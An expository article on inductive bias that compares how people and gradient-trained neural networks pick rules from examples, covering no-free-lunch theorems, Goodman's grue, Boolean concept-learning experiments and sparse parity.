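# How learning algorithms acquire simple rules that people cannot infer from the same examples

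## Why examples alone never fix a rule

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner receives labeled examples (photographs marked "cat" or "dog", emails marked "spam" or "not spam") and then has to label new cases. The learner ends up with a rule, which is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, including those it never saw. People do something similar when they work out from examples which plants sting, or how a foreign language forms its plurals. But a person and a neural network can learn different rules from the same examples. A network reliably learns some rules that can be written in one line but that people do not find when they study the same examples. This can happen because many different rules fit the same set of examples.

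### Five labels, eight rules

Take inputs made of three binary features, written as strings of three bits. There are 2³ = 8 such strings, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of them, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Abu Mostafa (2012), in *Learning From Data*, labels five of the eight inputs and asks what a learner now knows about the other three. The answer is nothing. Each of the three can still be 0 or 1, so eight rules fit the data perfectly, one for every way of filling in the blanks. Here are three of the eight:

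| Input | Given label | Odd number of ones | Exactly one 1 | First bit is 1, or exactly one of the other two is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whatever labels a learner guesses for the last three rows, one of the eight rules matches the guess on all three rows, three rules match it on two, three match it on one, and one matches it on none, so any guess gets half of the labels right on average across the eight rules.

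Larger problems leave even more rules that fit the examples. With 20 binary features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. If half of them are labeled, 2 to the power of 524,288 rules still fit. Only labeling every input narrows the rules to one, and then there are no inputs left to predict.

### Inductive bias

Suppose a learner has no preference among rules, so it keeps every rule that fits the examples and predicts by majority vote. On input 101, four of the eight rules give 1 and four give 0, and the vote also ties on 110 and 111. The learner can repeat the five labels it was given but cannot predict the other three. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980, and *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) treats his conclusion as the central insight of machine learning: any procedure that goes mechanically from data to conclusions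 must have an inductive bias, meaning something that makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the examples equally well.

The bias can come from the kind of model. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Linear regression fits a straight line, so it assumes that the quantity it predicts rises or falls in proportion to the features. A nearest-neighbour method copies the answers of the most similar training examples, so it assumes that similar inputs have similar answers. A bias can also rule out some concepts entirely. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a learner with a fixed language for expressing concepts cannot learn a concept that the language cannot describe, however many examples it sees.

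Biases show most clearly far from the data. AISafety.info describes someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the dots with straight lines and extends the outermost lines forever. The curve is fine between the dots, but for a month later, it predicts that energy will still be falling, although everybody knows that energy goes up and down.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, generalize the half-right count above. Averaged over all possible rules with equal weight, every learning algorithm is right on exactly half of the unseen binary cases. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. That conclusion has held up poorly, because giving every rule equal weight amounts to assuming that the labels of seen cases carry no information about unseen ones, which would make learning impossible. Sterkenburg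 and Grünwald see no reason to grant that assumption. A weaker result still holds and is more useful here. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly emphasizes that a learner's performance depends on how well its leanings match the rules that actually turn up.

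One reply is that a single, very general bias may be enough. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued that a bias towards simplicity lets one algorithm succeed on all structured problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, supplied evidence that real problems are structured in this sense. At most one in 512 bit strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits, yet they found that trained networks compress the labels of ordinary datasets far below their raw length. They also found that language models favour simple number sequences even before training. These findings help explain much of why one type of network works on so many problems. But two learners biased towards simplicity may still choose different rules, because they may measure simplicity differently.

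### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman built the best-known example of two rules that both fit all past data, though people will consider only one. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman's example calls a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, so the evidence for "all emeralds are green" is equally evidence for "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald first examined after t should be green under the first rule and blue under the second.

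"Grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date and that of "green" does not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains, people whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen". In their language, our word mentions a date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of grammar or meaning can show which one is legitimate.

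Goodman's answer was that people project "green" because it is *entrenched*, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions than "grue". This seems about right as a description of people. But it makes the choice depend on the habits of the people predicting rather than on emeralds, and a learner with a different history has no particular reason to make the same choice.

### Simple in which language?

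Most people's first reaction to grue is that "green" is simpler. The standard way to make this precise is description length, the length of the shortest statement of a rule in a given language. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) measures it by counting operators. "Less than 5" needs one (x < 5), and "between 5 and 10" needs three ((x > 5) AND (10 > x)). The measure has some psychological support. In 2000, the psychologist Jacob Feldman found that people have more trouble learning concepts whose shortest formulas are longer.

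Short rules are useful because there are few of them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that in a binary code where no complete description is the beginning of another, at most 2ᵏ rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A learner can then choose the shortest rule that fits the data. This is the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor.

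The trouble is the phrase "in a given language". *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) writes out "either a or b, but not both" using only AND, OR and NOT:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

That formula uses four operators, while a language with its own symbol for "exactly one of the two" needs only one. In the language of AND, OR and NOT, the rule in the table's last column takes five operators, one OR plus the four just shown. The odd-number rule takes many more (nesting the formula inside itself gives twelve). Every rule that fits the five labels and gives 101 the label 0 needs at least six, so a learner that picks the shortest fitting rule will label 101 with a 1. If the language also has a single operator for "an odd number of these are 1", the odd-number rule becomes the shortest, and the same learner, given the same five examples, labels 101 with a 0.

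The length of a rule depends on the operators available to write it, and this holds beyond tiny examples. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports the figures for all 65,536 rules on four binary features. With nine operators, every rule can be written in eight symbols or fewer. Some rules require sixteen symbols when NAND ("not both") is the only operator, and some require thirty-five when only OR and NOT are available. Notation also affects length outside logic. The unit circle is r = 1 in polar coordinates and x² + y² = 1 in Cartesian coordinates, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about scientific equations in general.

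A well-known attempt to measure simplicity independently of the choice of language uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Switching programming languages provably changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. The constant hardly matters for very complex objects, but it can easily exceed the length of a one-line rule. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the extreme case of a language with a built-in command for the object in question, which makes the object's complexity trivially small.

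It is unclear which language people or networks use. In *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) found that networks need more effort to learn logically more complex rules, but the strength of this relationship depends on which operators are allowed. When they later tried in simulations to infer the underlying operators from learning data, they succeeded in well under one percent of cases.

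Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest measuring ease of learning directly. They conjecture that all sufficiently general learners rank the meanings that human languages express in much the same order of difficulty. Two quite different kinds of network do rank quantifiers (words like "most" and "at least four") similarly. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik say the conjecture is false if extended to every sort of rule. If it did hold that widely, rules that networks learn easily and people miss would be rare.

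### Learnable in what sense?

"Learnable" can mean that the examples determine the rule. Strictly, as the eight inputs show, they never do until every input has a label. With a restricted set of allowed rules and a little tolerance for error, they nearly can. If the true rule belongs to an allowed set H and the examples are a random sample, then

N ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

examples are enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits them is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source. Allow every rule on n binary features, and ln |H| grows as 2ⁿ, as fast as the number of inputs. The University of Lübeck's *Computational Learning Theory* slides conclude that a learner which merely fits the data then does no better than a lookup table. Allow only rules with descriptions of at most 100 bits, and about 7,400 examples suffice for 1%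 error with 99% confidence, however many features there are.

It can also mean that some efficient algorithm finds the rule. Those 7,400 examples may determine a 100-bit rule almost completely, but trying all 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions would take longer than the age of the universe. Ngo states the usual requirement in lecture slides for a course at the University at Buffalo. Once a way of writing rules down is fixed, the algorithm's running time must grow only polynomially with the number of examples and the length of the rule.

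Whether a particular learner, trained in a particular way, finds the rule is an empirical question, and small changes to the set-up can alter the answer. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes networks that learned to turn English statements into questions. Two rules explain how "The boy can sing" becomes "Can the boy sing?": move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The boy who is smiling can sing", where moving the first auxiliary yields "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" instead of "Can the boy who is smiling sing?" Recurrent networks, an older type that reads one word at a time, learned a rule based on word order. Later language models, which other researchers trained on the same dataset with a different training objective, learned the rule based on sentence structure.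 The training method also matters in sparse parity, where the task is to determine whether the number of ones among k hidden positions of an n-bit string is odd. Algebra recovers the rule quickly from error-free labels, while gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which people train networks, can be very slow.

### Intended rules and spurious cues

In the sentence experiments, the researchers had an intended rule in mind. An intended rule is the rule someone used to label the examples, or the one the designer wants learned. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended rule. Suppose a diner keeps its decaf in pots with orange handles, and throughout a new waiter's first week those pots are also on the left. Handle color is the intended rule and position is a spurious cue. A waiter who goes by position makes no mistakes that week,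 but pours the wrong coffee once someone rearranges the pots. Position is spurious because the diner's policy is to mark decaf by handle color, but that policy is not in the data, so nothing in the first week showed the waiter that position was the wrong thing to learn.

### Inferring, understanding and applying

Three abilities are easy to confuse. People may be able to infer a rule from labelled examples with no further help, understand it once somebody tells them, or apply it by eye, labelling a new case without instruments or long calculation.

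Understanding a rule, applying it and inferring it from examples are separate abilities, and people can have some without the others. Anyone who hears "The number of dark pixels in this photograph is odd" understands it, but nobody can apply it by looking. Children infer the grammar of their first language and apply it all day, but few adults can state its rules. People normally call a concept human-interpretable if people can understand and apply it, even though they often could not have inferred it from examples.

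People may miss a rule because they cannot perceive the feature it depends on, such as a difference of one grey level spread across an image. More examples do not help with that, though amplifying the difference might. In other cases people can see every feature, but there are too many combinations to try. If three unknown columns decide the label in a dataset with 40 yes-or-no columns, there are 9,880 choices of columns and 256 rules for each choice, or about 2.5 million candidates. A computer can check them in moments, but that is far too many to check by hand. People may also see the feature and be able to think of the rule, but rank another rule first, as everyone does with green and grue. Someone who has decided that the five labels in the table mean "exactly one 1" has no reason to consider "an odd number of ones". The labels for 101 and 110 would not change their mind, because both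 rules give 0 there, but the label for 111 would.

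## Which simple rules people fail to infer

The best-known experiment on which rules people find hard to learn dates from 1961. The psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used eight objects that differed in three features with two values each, such as shape (square or triangle), color (black or white) and size (large or small). They divided the objects into two categories of four. Participants saw one object at a time, guessed its category and were told the right answer, until they stopped making mistakes.

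There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight. Most of these repeat the same kind of rule with different features, such as "the squares" and "the large ones." Grouping the repeats together leaves six types.

Shepard's team tested only six people. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students, 40 for each type, in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (1994). The table gives the students' share of wrong answers over 25 blocks of 16 trials. Students who mastered a rule were counted as making no mistakes after that.

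| Type | Objects in the first category | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 1.0% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 3.2% |
| III | Large squares and small black objects | 6.1% |
| IV | Objects with at least two of: square, black, large | 6.5% |
| V | Squares, except that the small white square and the small white triangle change places | 7.5% |
| VI | Objects with an odd number of: square, black, large | 14.3% |

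People found Type I easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, and then Type VI. This order was clear and matched the one found in 1961, but the differences among Types III, IV and V were too small to be statistically reliable. In the fifth block, people made no mistakes on Type I but still got 22% of Type VI wrong.

People learned Type II more easily than Types III to V. This was surprising because theories in which people label an object by its resemblance to others they have seen predicted the opposite. Shepard's team suggested that people learn to ignore size, which doesn't matter in Type II, whereas Types III to V require attention to all three features.

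Type VI is three-bit parity, a rule that can be stated in one line, but psychologists who study it tend to give the rule little attention. Nosofsky and colleagues put the odd-number rule in an endnote, and their main text describes a rule for Type VI as amounting to a list of the objects. *Learning Type I and Type II regularities* (2025) calls Type VI unstructured and treats memorizing every object as the only way to solve it. Participants probably do memorize the objects. Of the 40 people who worked on Type VI in 1994, 36 eventually mastered it, and eight objects are few enough to learn by heart.

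Memorizing stops working as the number of features grows. With 20 features, someone who had memorized a thousand objects would know fewer than one label in a thousand. Similarity wouldn't help with the rest, because under parity over all 20 features, changing any single feature flips the label, so copying the label of an object that differs in only one feature always gives the wrong answer.

These experiments also did not test how well people extend a rule to new cases. Participants repeatedly saw all eight objects with the answers, so the error rates measure only how hard a set of labels is to learn.

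### The shortest formula

Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) expanded the set of rule types from six to 41, covering every rule with three or four features and two, three or four examples. The objects were "amoebas" whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. People had 10 to 20 seconds to study a screen with all the examples of a species at the top and all the other amoebas below. They then sorted every amoeba from memory.

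Feldman measured a rule's length by counting how many times features appear in its shortest formula using AND, OR and NOT. "(Black and square) or (black and not square)" contains four feature terms but is equivalent to "black", so its length is 1. "(Black and square) or (not black and not square)" has no shorter equivalent, so its length is 4. Shepard's six types have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which exactly matches their order of difficulty.

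Feldman then checked how much of the variation in accuracy the lengths accounted for in each family of rules:

| Features | Examples | Types in the family | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 98% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 98% |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 88% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 78% |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 37% |
| 4 | 4 | 19 | 52% |

The two best fits are less impressive than they look, since each is a line through three points. The two weakest families contain 25 of the 41 types. Over all the data, formula length and one other factor together explained about half of the variation. The other factor was whether the smaller group of amoebas was the one labeled as the species, in which case people did better. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), attribute almost 20 percentage points of the total to that factor alone.

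Some of the lengths were also wrong. *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* (Vigo, 2006) pointed out that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. Feldman's formula for Type III mentions features six times, but "large squares and small black objects" mentions them only four times. With the corrections that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird list, the six lengths become 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Type III now ties with Type II, although the students of 1994 made almost twice as many mistakes on Type III. Types III, IV and V have different lengths, although people find them about equally hard. *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009) reported that nine of the 41 lengths were wrong.

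Correcting the lengths weakens their predictions only moderately for Shepard's types, because no easier type gets a longer length than a harder one. For the larger dataset, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the correct lengths predict difficulty much less well than Feldman's did.

The predictions also get worse if the language has an operator for "one or the other, but not both". With that operator, Type VI, the parity rule, needs only three mentions, fewer than Type III. If people thought in such a language, parity would be one of the easier rules, but people find it the hardest. Whatever language people use, it doesn't seem to have a short way of expressing "odd".

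Vigo's own measure does without formulas. Take the objects in a category, change one feature of each, and note what share of them stay in the category. For Type I ("squares") the shares are 0 for shape, 1 for color and 1 for size. For Type VI all three are 0, because any single change turns odd into even. If a category has m members and the shares are s₁, s₂ and s₃, its complexity is

m / (1 + √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²))

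which gives 4/(1 + √2) ≈ 1.66 for Type I, then 2.00, 2.14, 2.14 and 2.34, and 4.00 for Type VI. This fits the classic order well, and it explains about 42% of the variation in Feldman's data. A revised measure that Feldman published in 2006 explains about 50%.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird prefer their own theory, in which people keep a list of possibilities in mind and drop features that turn out not to matter. Type I shrinks to one possibility ("square"), while Type VI stays at four because every feature always matters. The number of possibilities left explains 57% of the variation in human difficulty, which is the highest of these figures but still leaves much unexplained.

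### Weighing one rule against another

Formula length measures how difficult a rule is, but it doesn't predict which rule a person will settle on after a particular set of examples. Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues built a model to predict this in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008). The model is based on Bayes' theorem, so a rule's probability after the examples is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the examples if the rule is true (the likelihood).

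The prior comes from a small grammar. A rule is a list of alternatives, each alternative is a list of conditions, and each condition gives one feature a value. Building a rule involves choosing whether to add each further alternative or condition, and which feature and value to use in each condition. The probability of the rule is the product of the probabilities of these choices, which gives long rules small priors. Goodman and colleagues had no reason to fix the probability p of adding at any particular value, so they averaged over all values. For example, adding once and then stopping has probability p(1 − p), which averages to 1/6.

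The likelihood allows for mislabeled examples. Each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's score by e⁻ᵇ, where a small b means wrong labels are common.

Their illustration has nine objects with four features each. The members of the category are 0001, 0101, 0100, 0010 and 1000, and the non-members are 0011, 1001, 1110 and 1111. "The first feature is 0" is a simple rule that gets two of them wrong, 1000 and 0011. A more complex rule gets all nine right: "the first and third features are 0, or the second and fourth are 0". The calculation goes like this:

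| Factor | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adding alternatives, then stopping | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Adding conditions, then stopping | 1/6 | 1/105 |
| Choosing the features | 1/4 | 1/840 |
| Choosing their values | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Prior (product of the above) | 1/288 | 1/16,934,400 |
| Likelihood | e⁻²ᵇ | 1 |

(Goodman and colleagues print half this prior for the simple rule, but their own factors multiply to 1/288.)

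Before any examples, the simple rule is 58,800 times as probable as the complex one. With b = 1, the simple rule's two mistakes reduce the odds to about 8,000 to 1. In this model, repeating the same examples makes it less believable that they are mislabeled, so each further pass multiplies the odds by another e⁻². The simple rule is still ahead by 2.7 to 1 after five passes, but the complex rule leads by 2.8 to 1 after six.

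Goodman and colleagues saw the same switch when they ran the model over many rules at once. Single-feature rules were the most probable at b = 1, and the complex rule was the most probable at b = 6, although it had only 5.9% of the total probability. The model's predictions agreed well with people's judgments in several classic experiments.

By the same arithmetic, three-bit parity has a very small prior, because the grammar has only conditions on single features and no way to count them. To express parity, the grammar needs four alternatives with three conditions each. Even summed over all 31,104 orders in which these can be written, the prior is about 4 in 10 trillion, against 1 in 216 for "squares".

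### What wrong answers have in common

A Bayesian model has only the biases its designers gave it. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) trained a neural network to imitate such models, trained it further on people's answers, and examined what had changed.

In one task, a hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100, and people judge which other numbers it would produce. When the examples were 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53. People mostly missed that rule or found it unconvincing, though it is very short and presumably all of them could have applied it if told. In the retrained network, the weight on "even numbers" rose from 0.05 to 0.46. When the examples were 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gave "multiples of 8" a probability near 1, while people were also drawn to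 even numbers and numbers ending in 8.

Colored shapes gave a similar result. When the rule was "the largest blue object in the set", people partly accepted a blue object that wasn't the largest. The Bayesian model for this task could use rules that compare objects and include phrases like "for all" and "there exists". Training the network on human answers moved it away from such rules and towards single features. The rules that best matched its behavior became 2.2 operations shorter on average.

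For Shepard's objects, Lake and colleagues started from Goodman's model. Taking human answers into account raised the share of single-feature rules at the end of the first block from 2% to 17% for participants aged 18 to 21, and to 5% for those aged 60 to 87. People apparently give single features even more weight than they have in Goodman's prior. Lake and colleagues also describe Type II as about as hard as Types III to V, which fits the corrected formula lengths better than the 1994 results do.

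LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for programs that reproduce wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, people see a few pairs of colored grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer. They found such programs for about half of 7,402 wrong answers.

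One puzzle asks people to color every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that picks the rightmost shape instead, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Mistakes like this, which apply the right operation based on the wrong attribute, made up 45% of the errors that LeGris and colleagues could explain on the 400 puzzles with hand-written solutions. The programs that matched wrong answers to those puzzles came from an editing procedure and were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The same procedure shortened programs by only 5% when the answer was right.

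Only 1.7% of the explained errors came from a program that reproduced every example, so very few people went wrong by finding a different rule that fit them all. Another 21% came from programs that reproduced only some of the examples, more often the first ones on the screen than the last. LeGris and colleagues think people stop at a rule that seems good enough. This is plausible, but their method finds only programs that are close to the correct one and no longer than it.

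This evidence suggests that people build rules from single attributes they can see or read off, such as a color, a size, a position or the last digit of a number. They join a few of these with "and", "or" and "not". They can also compare objects or talk about all of them at once, but they do so less readily than the models predict. Both teams had to supply the vocabulary for describing people's rules, so they could easily have missed a building block that neither team thought of.

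### What makes a rule hard

Interaction between features is the best-documented obstacle. In Type IV, any one feature gives the right category for six of the eight objects, so a person can start with a rule such as "squares" and then correct it for the other two. In Type VI, any rule that uses only one or two features is right for four of the eight, which is no better than chance. Someone who starts with a partial rule and tries to improve it therefore can't tell whether they are on the right track until they have all three features. When the three are hidden among many others, the person also can't tell how close a wrong set is to the right one.

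Rules that add up many small contributions are also difficult because each feature alone can be a weak clue. Type IV is the smallest example, with three features that count equally. With 21 features, any one of them agrees with the majority only about 59% of the time, so a person who checks features one by one won't find a good rule. "Most of the features are present" is still a short sentence, but writing it in Goodman's grammar would take 352,716 alternatives.

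The direct evidence on sums is more limited. A classic 1981 experiment found that people learn categories no more easily when a weighted sum of the features can separate them than when it can't. *Linear separability and human category learning* (Levering, Conaway and Kurtz) casts some doubt on that result because the sample was small and the method unusual. Even if the result is correct, it shows only that people have no special talent for sums.

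A rule can be much easier to infer when people have a word for the pattern. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird asked people to work out how three switches controlled a light and to describe the rule. Only 2% of the descriptions were the shortest possible formulas using AND, OR and NOT, and many used expressions such as "in the same position". Every theory predicted that one of the rules would be hard, but people found it easy because they could describe the light as coming on when the switches were "all on or all off".

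Kemp, a psychologist, proposed in 2009 that people generalize over objects more readily than over features. That may be part of the explanation, since three switches are three objects, while "square, black and large" are three features of one object. Parity and majority in Shepard's task both require counting the features of one object.

Jung and Hummel, in *Making Probabilistic Relational Categories Learnable* (2014), studied categories defined by relations between objects, where no single relation holds for every member. Such categories should be extremely hard to learn if, as some theories hold, people look for what all the examples share. People did much better when the researchers asked which object was "winning" instead of asking for a category, perhaps because winning is a familiar idea that helped them combine several imperfect clues.

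Shepard's squares, Feldman's amoebas and ARC's colored grids all have features that people already have words for. None of these experiments measures how much harder a rule is to infer when its features have no name.

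## Which simple rules gradient descent can reach

People find three-bit parity hard partly because no single feature gives them a half-right answer to improve on. Gradient descent has the same problem, since it also works by small improvements. A neural network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Gradient descent calculates how the error on the training examples would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this thousands of times. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses only a small random batch of examples at each step. The rule a network learns depends on which rules random weights tend to produce and which rules a long series of small improvements can reach.

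### Rules from random weights

Take a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. The inputs are +1 or −1. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. There are 16 possible rules on two inputs, and some choice of weights produces each of them. If all 16 were equally likely, each would turn up 6.25% of the time. But if every weight and constant comes independently from the same bell curve around zero, the chances are quite different:

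| Rule | Rules of this kind | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always +1, or always −1 | 2 | 22.1% |
| Copy one input, or reverse it | 4 | 6.7% |
| Single out one of the four input pairs (as "both" and "either" do) | 8 | 3.6% |
| "Exactly one input is +1", or its opposite | 2 | 0.14% |

Before training, this network is about 160 times as likely to compute "always +1" as "exactly one input is +1" (two-bit parity). The difference comes entirely from how many settings of the weights produce each rule.

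Larger networks also tend toward simple functions, according to research that Paren (2026) summarizes in *Sometimes less is more*. Valle-Perez and colleagues suggested in 2019 that networks generalize well because most settings of their weights give simple functions. Scimeca and colleagues found in 2021 that most of the settings that fit the training data also give simple functions. Researchers disagree on what "simple" means. Some count the straight pieces in the boundary between the two classes, some count the weights a network needs to compute the function, and others use the length of the shortest program that computes it. Paren expects these measures to agree on most functions that weren't designed to make them disagree.

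Sensitivity is a measure that doesn't depend on a language for writing rules down. The sensitivity of a rule at one input is the number of single-bit changes that would flip the label. Averaging over all inputs gives the rule's average sensitivity. For "the first bit is 1", it is exactly 1, because only a change to the first bit matters. For parity over k bits it is k, because a change to any of the k bits flips the label. On strings of 50 bits, it varies widely:

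| Rule on 50 bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 |
| The first bit is 1 | 1 |
| An odd number of ones among three given bits | 3 |
| More ones than zeros | 5.6 |
| Labels assigned by coin flips | about 25 |
| An odd number of ones among all 50 bits | 50 |

In the tiny network, the average sensitivities are 0 for the constant rules, 1 for the next two kinds and 2 for parity, so random weights favor the less sensitive rules. This preference helps when similar inputs tend to have the same label. Under the first-bit rule, for example, changing one random bit of a string leaves its label the same 98% of the time. Parity over all 50 bits takes only one line to state but is more sensitive than random labels, so a learner that favors less sensitive rules doesn't necessarily favor rules with short descriptions.

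### How architecture changes the bias

The arrangement of a network's units affects which rules it learns easily. Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks Need Inductive Bias to Learn Equality Relations*, trained small networks with ten hidden units to decide whether two strings of bits were the same. A feed-forward network, the plainest type, passes its input through successive layers of units. They also tried adding units that compute |x − y| for each pair of corresponding bits, either next to the inputs or in the hidden layer. The table gives the accuracy on new pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

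| Bits per string | Plain network | Difference units next to the inputs | Difference units in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 82% | 100% |
| 3 | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 37% | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 52% | 75% | 100% |
| 30 | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| 100 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Checking whether two bits are equal is a two-bit parity problem, because they are equal exactly when their sum is even. To compare two ten-bit strings, the network has to learn which bits to pair, solve ten of these problems, and combine the results. The difference units pair and compare the bits in advance, since |x − y| is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The network then only has to learn whether the differences add up to zero. This help is very specific to the task. When the task was to recognize a string written backwards, the same units compared the wrong pairs, and accuracy was only 58%.

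These networks had little chance to learn equality without a built-in comparison. There were only eight pairs of two-bit strings, six of them used for training. For longer strings there were at most 2,000 pairs, and training stopped after 20 passes through the data. Weyde and Kopparti found that adding layers and units made little difference, but they didn't try much more data. The results are good evidence that a built-in comparison makes equality easy to learn, but only weak evidence that plain networks can't learn it.

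Paren compared plain feed-forward networks with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer treats its input as a sequence, and each position can use information from other positions. The task was to compute the parity of a random half of the bits in a string of d bits.

Both types learned the parity rule perfectly from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings. They could have memorized the labels instead, so their biases favored parity.

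The two types responded differently to more data. With ten times as many examples and the same 10,000 training steps, the plain network could manage 22 bits instead of 16. The transformer got worse. For 18-bit strings, its accuracy was as follows:

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training data | 10,000 steps: new data | Steps in proportion to data: training data | Steps in proportion to data: new data |
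|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples and only 10,000 steps, the transformer couldn't even fit its training data. With 100,000 steps, it learned the rule perfectly. A more varied dataset slows the transformer down but doesn't stop it from learning. (In the row for 8,000 examples, both settings amount to 10,000 steps, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% gives some idea of how much these results vary by chance.)

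Wrong labels in the training data harmed the plain networks relatively more than the transformers, and the plain networks tended to memorize them. The transformers suffered relatively more from longer strings. Paren attributes both effects to a stronger preference for simple functions in transformers. That may be right, but the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights, a lower learning rate and different safeguards against memorizing, any of which could have contributed.

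In another of Paren's experiments, each input contained five short parities as spurious cues, which matched the label 60% of the time, and a longer parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both types of network fitted their training data almost perfectly. But once the reliable parity was ten bits long, they struggled to learn it and relied on the weaker cues and memorization instead. When the weak parities were only two bits long, the networks struggled only once the reliable parity reached 14 bits.

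### Three positions out of fifty

Sparse parity makes it possible to calculate how much harder a rule is for gradient descent than for other methods. Suppose each input is a random string of 50 bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of ones appear at three hidden positions. There are

50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600

ways to choose the three positions. Two different choices give the same label on exactly half of all strings, so each random example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is 19,599 / 2²⁰, or about 0.02. Twenty examples are therefore usually enough to determine the rule, and a computer can check all 19,600 candidates in an instant.

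Another method is to solve equations. Write hᵢ = 1 if position i counts and hᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. Every example then gives a linear equation in which only odd and even matter. With three bits, for instance, the examples 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0 give

h₁ + h₂ = 1, h₂ + h₃ = 1, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 0 (where 1 + 1 = 0).

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives h₃ = 1, and then h₂ = 0 and h₁ = 1, so the first and third positions count. This method, called Gaussian elimination, needs at least 50 examples to find 50 unknowns, and 60 are enough 99.9% of the time. It takes about 50³ = 125,000 elementary operations and works just as well if 25 positions count instead of three.

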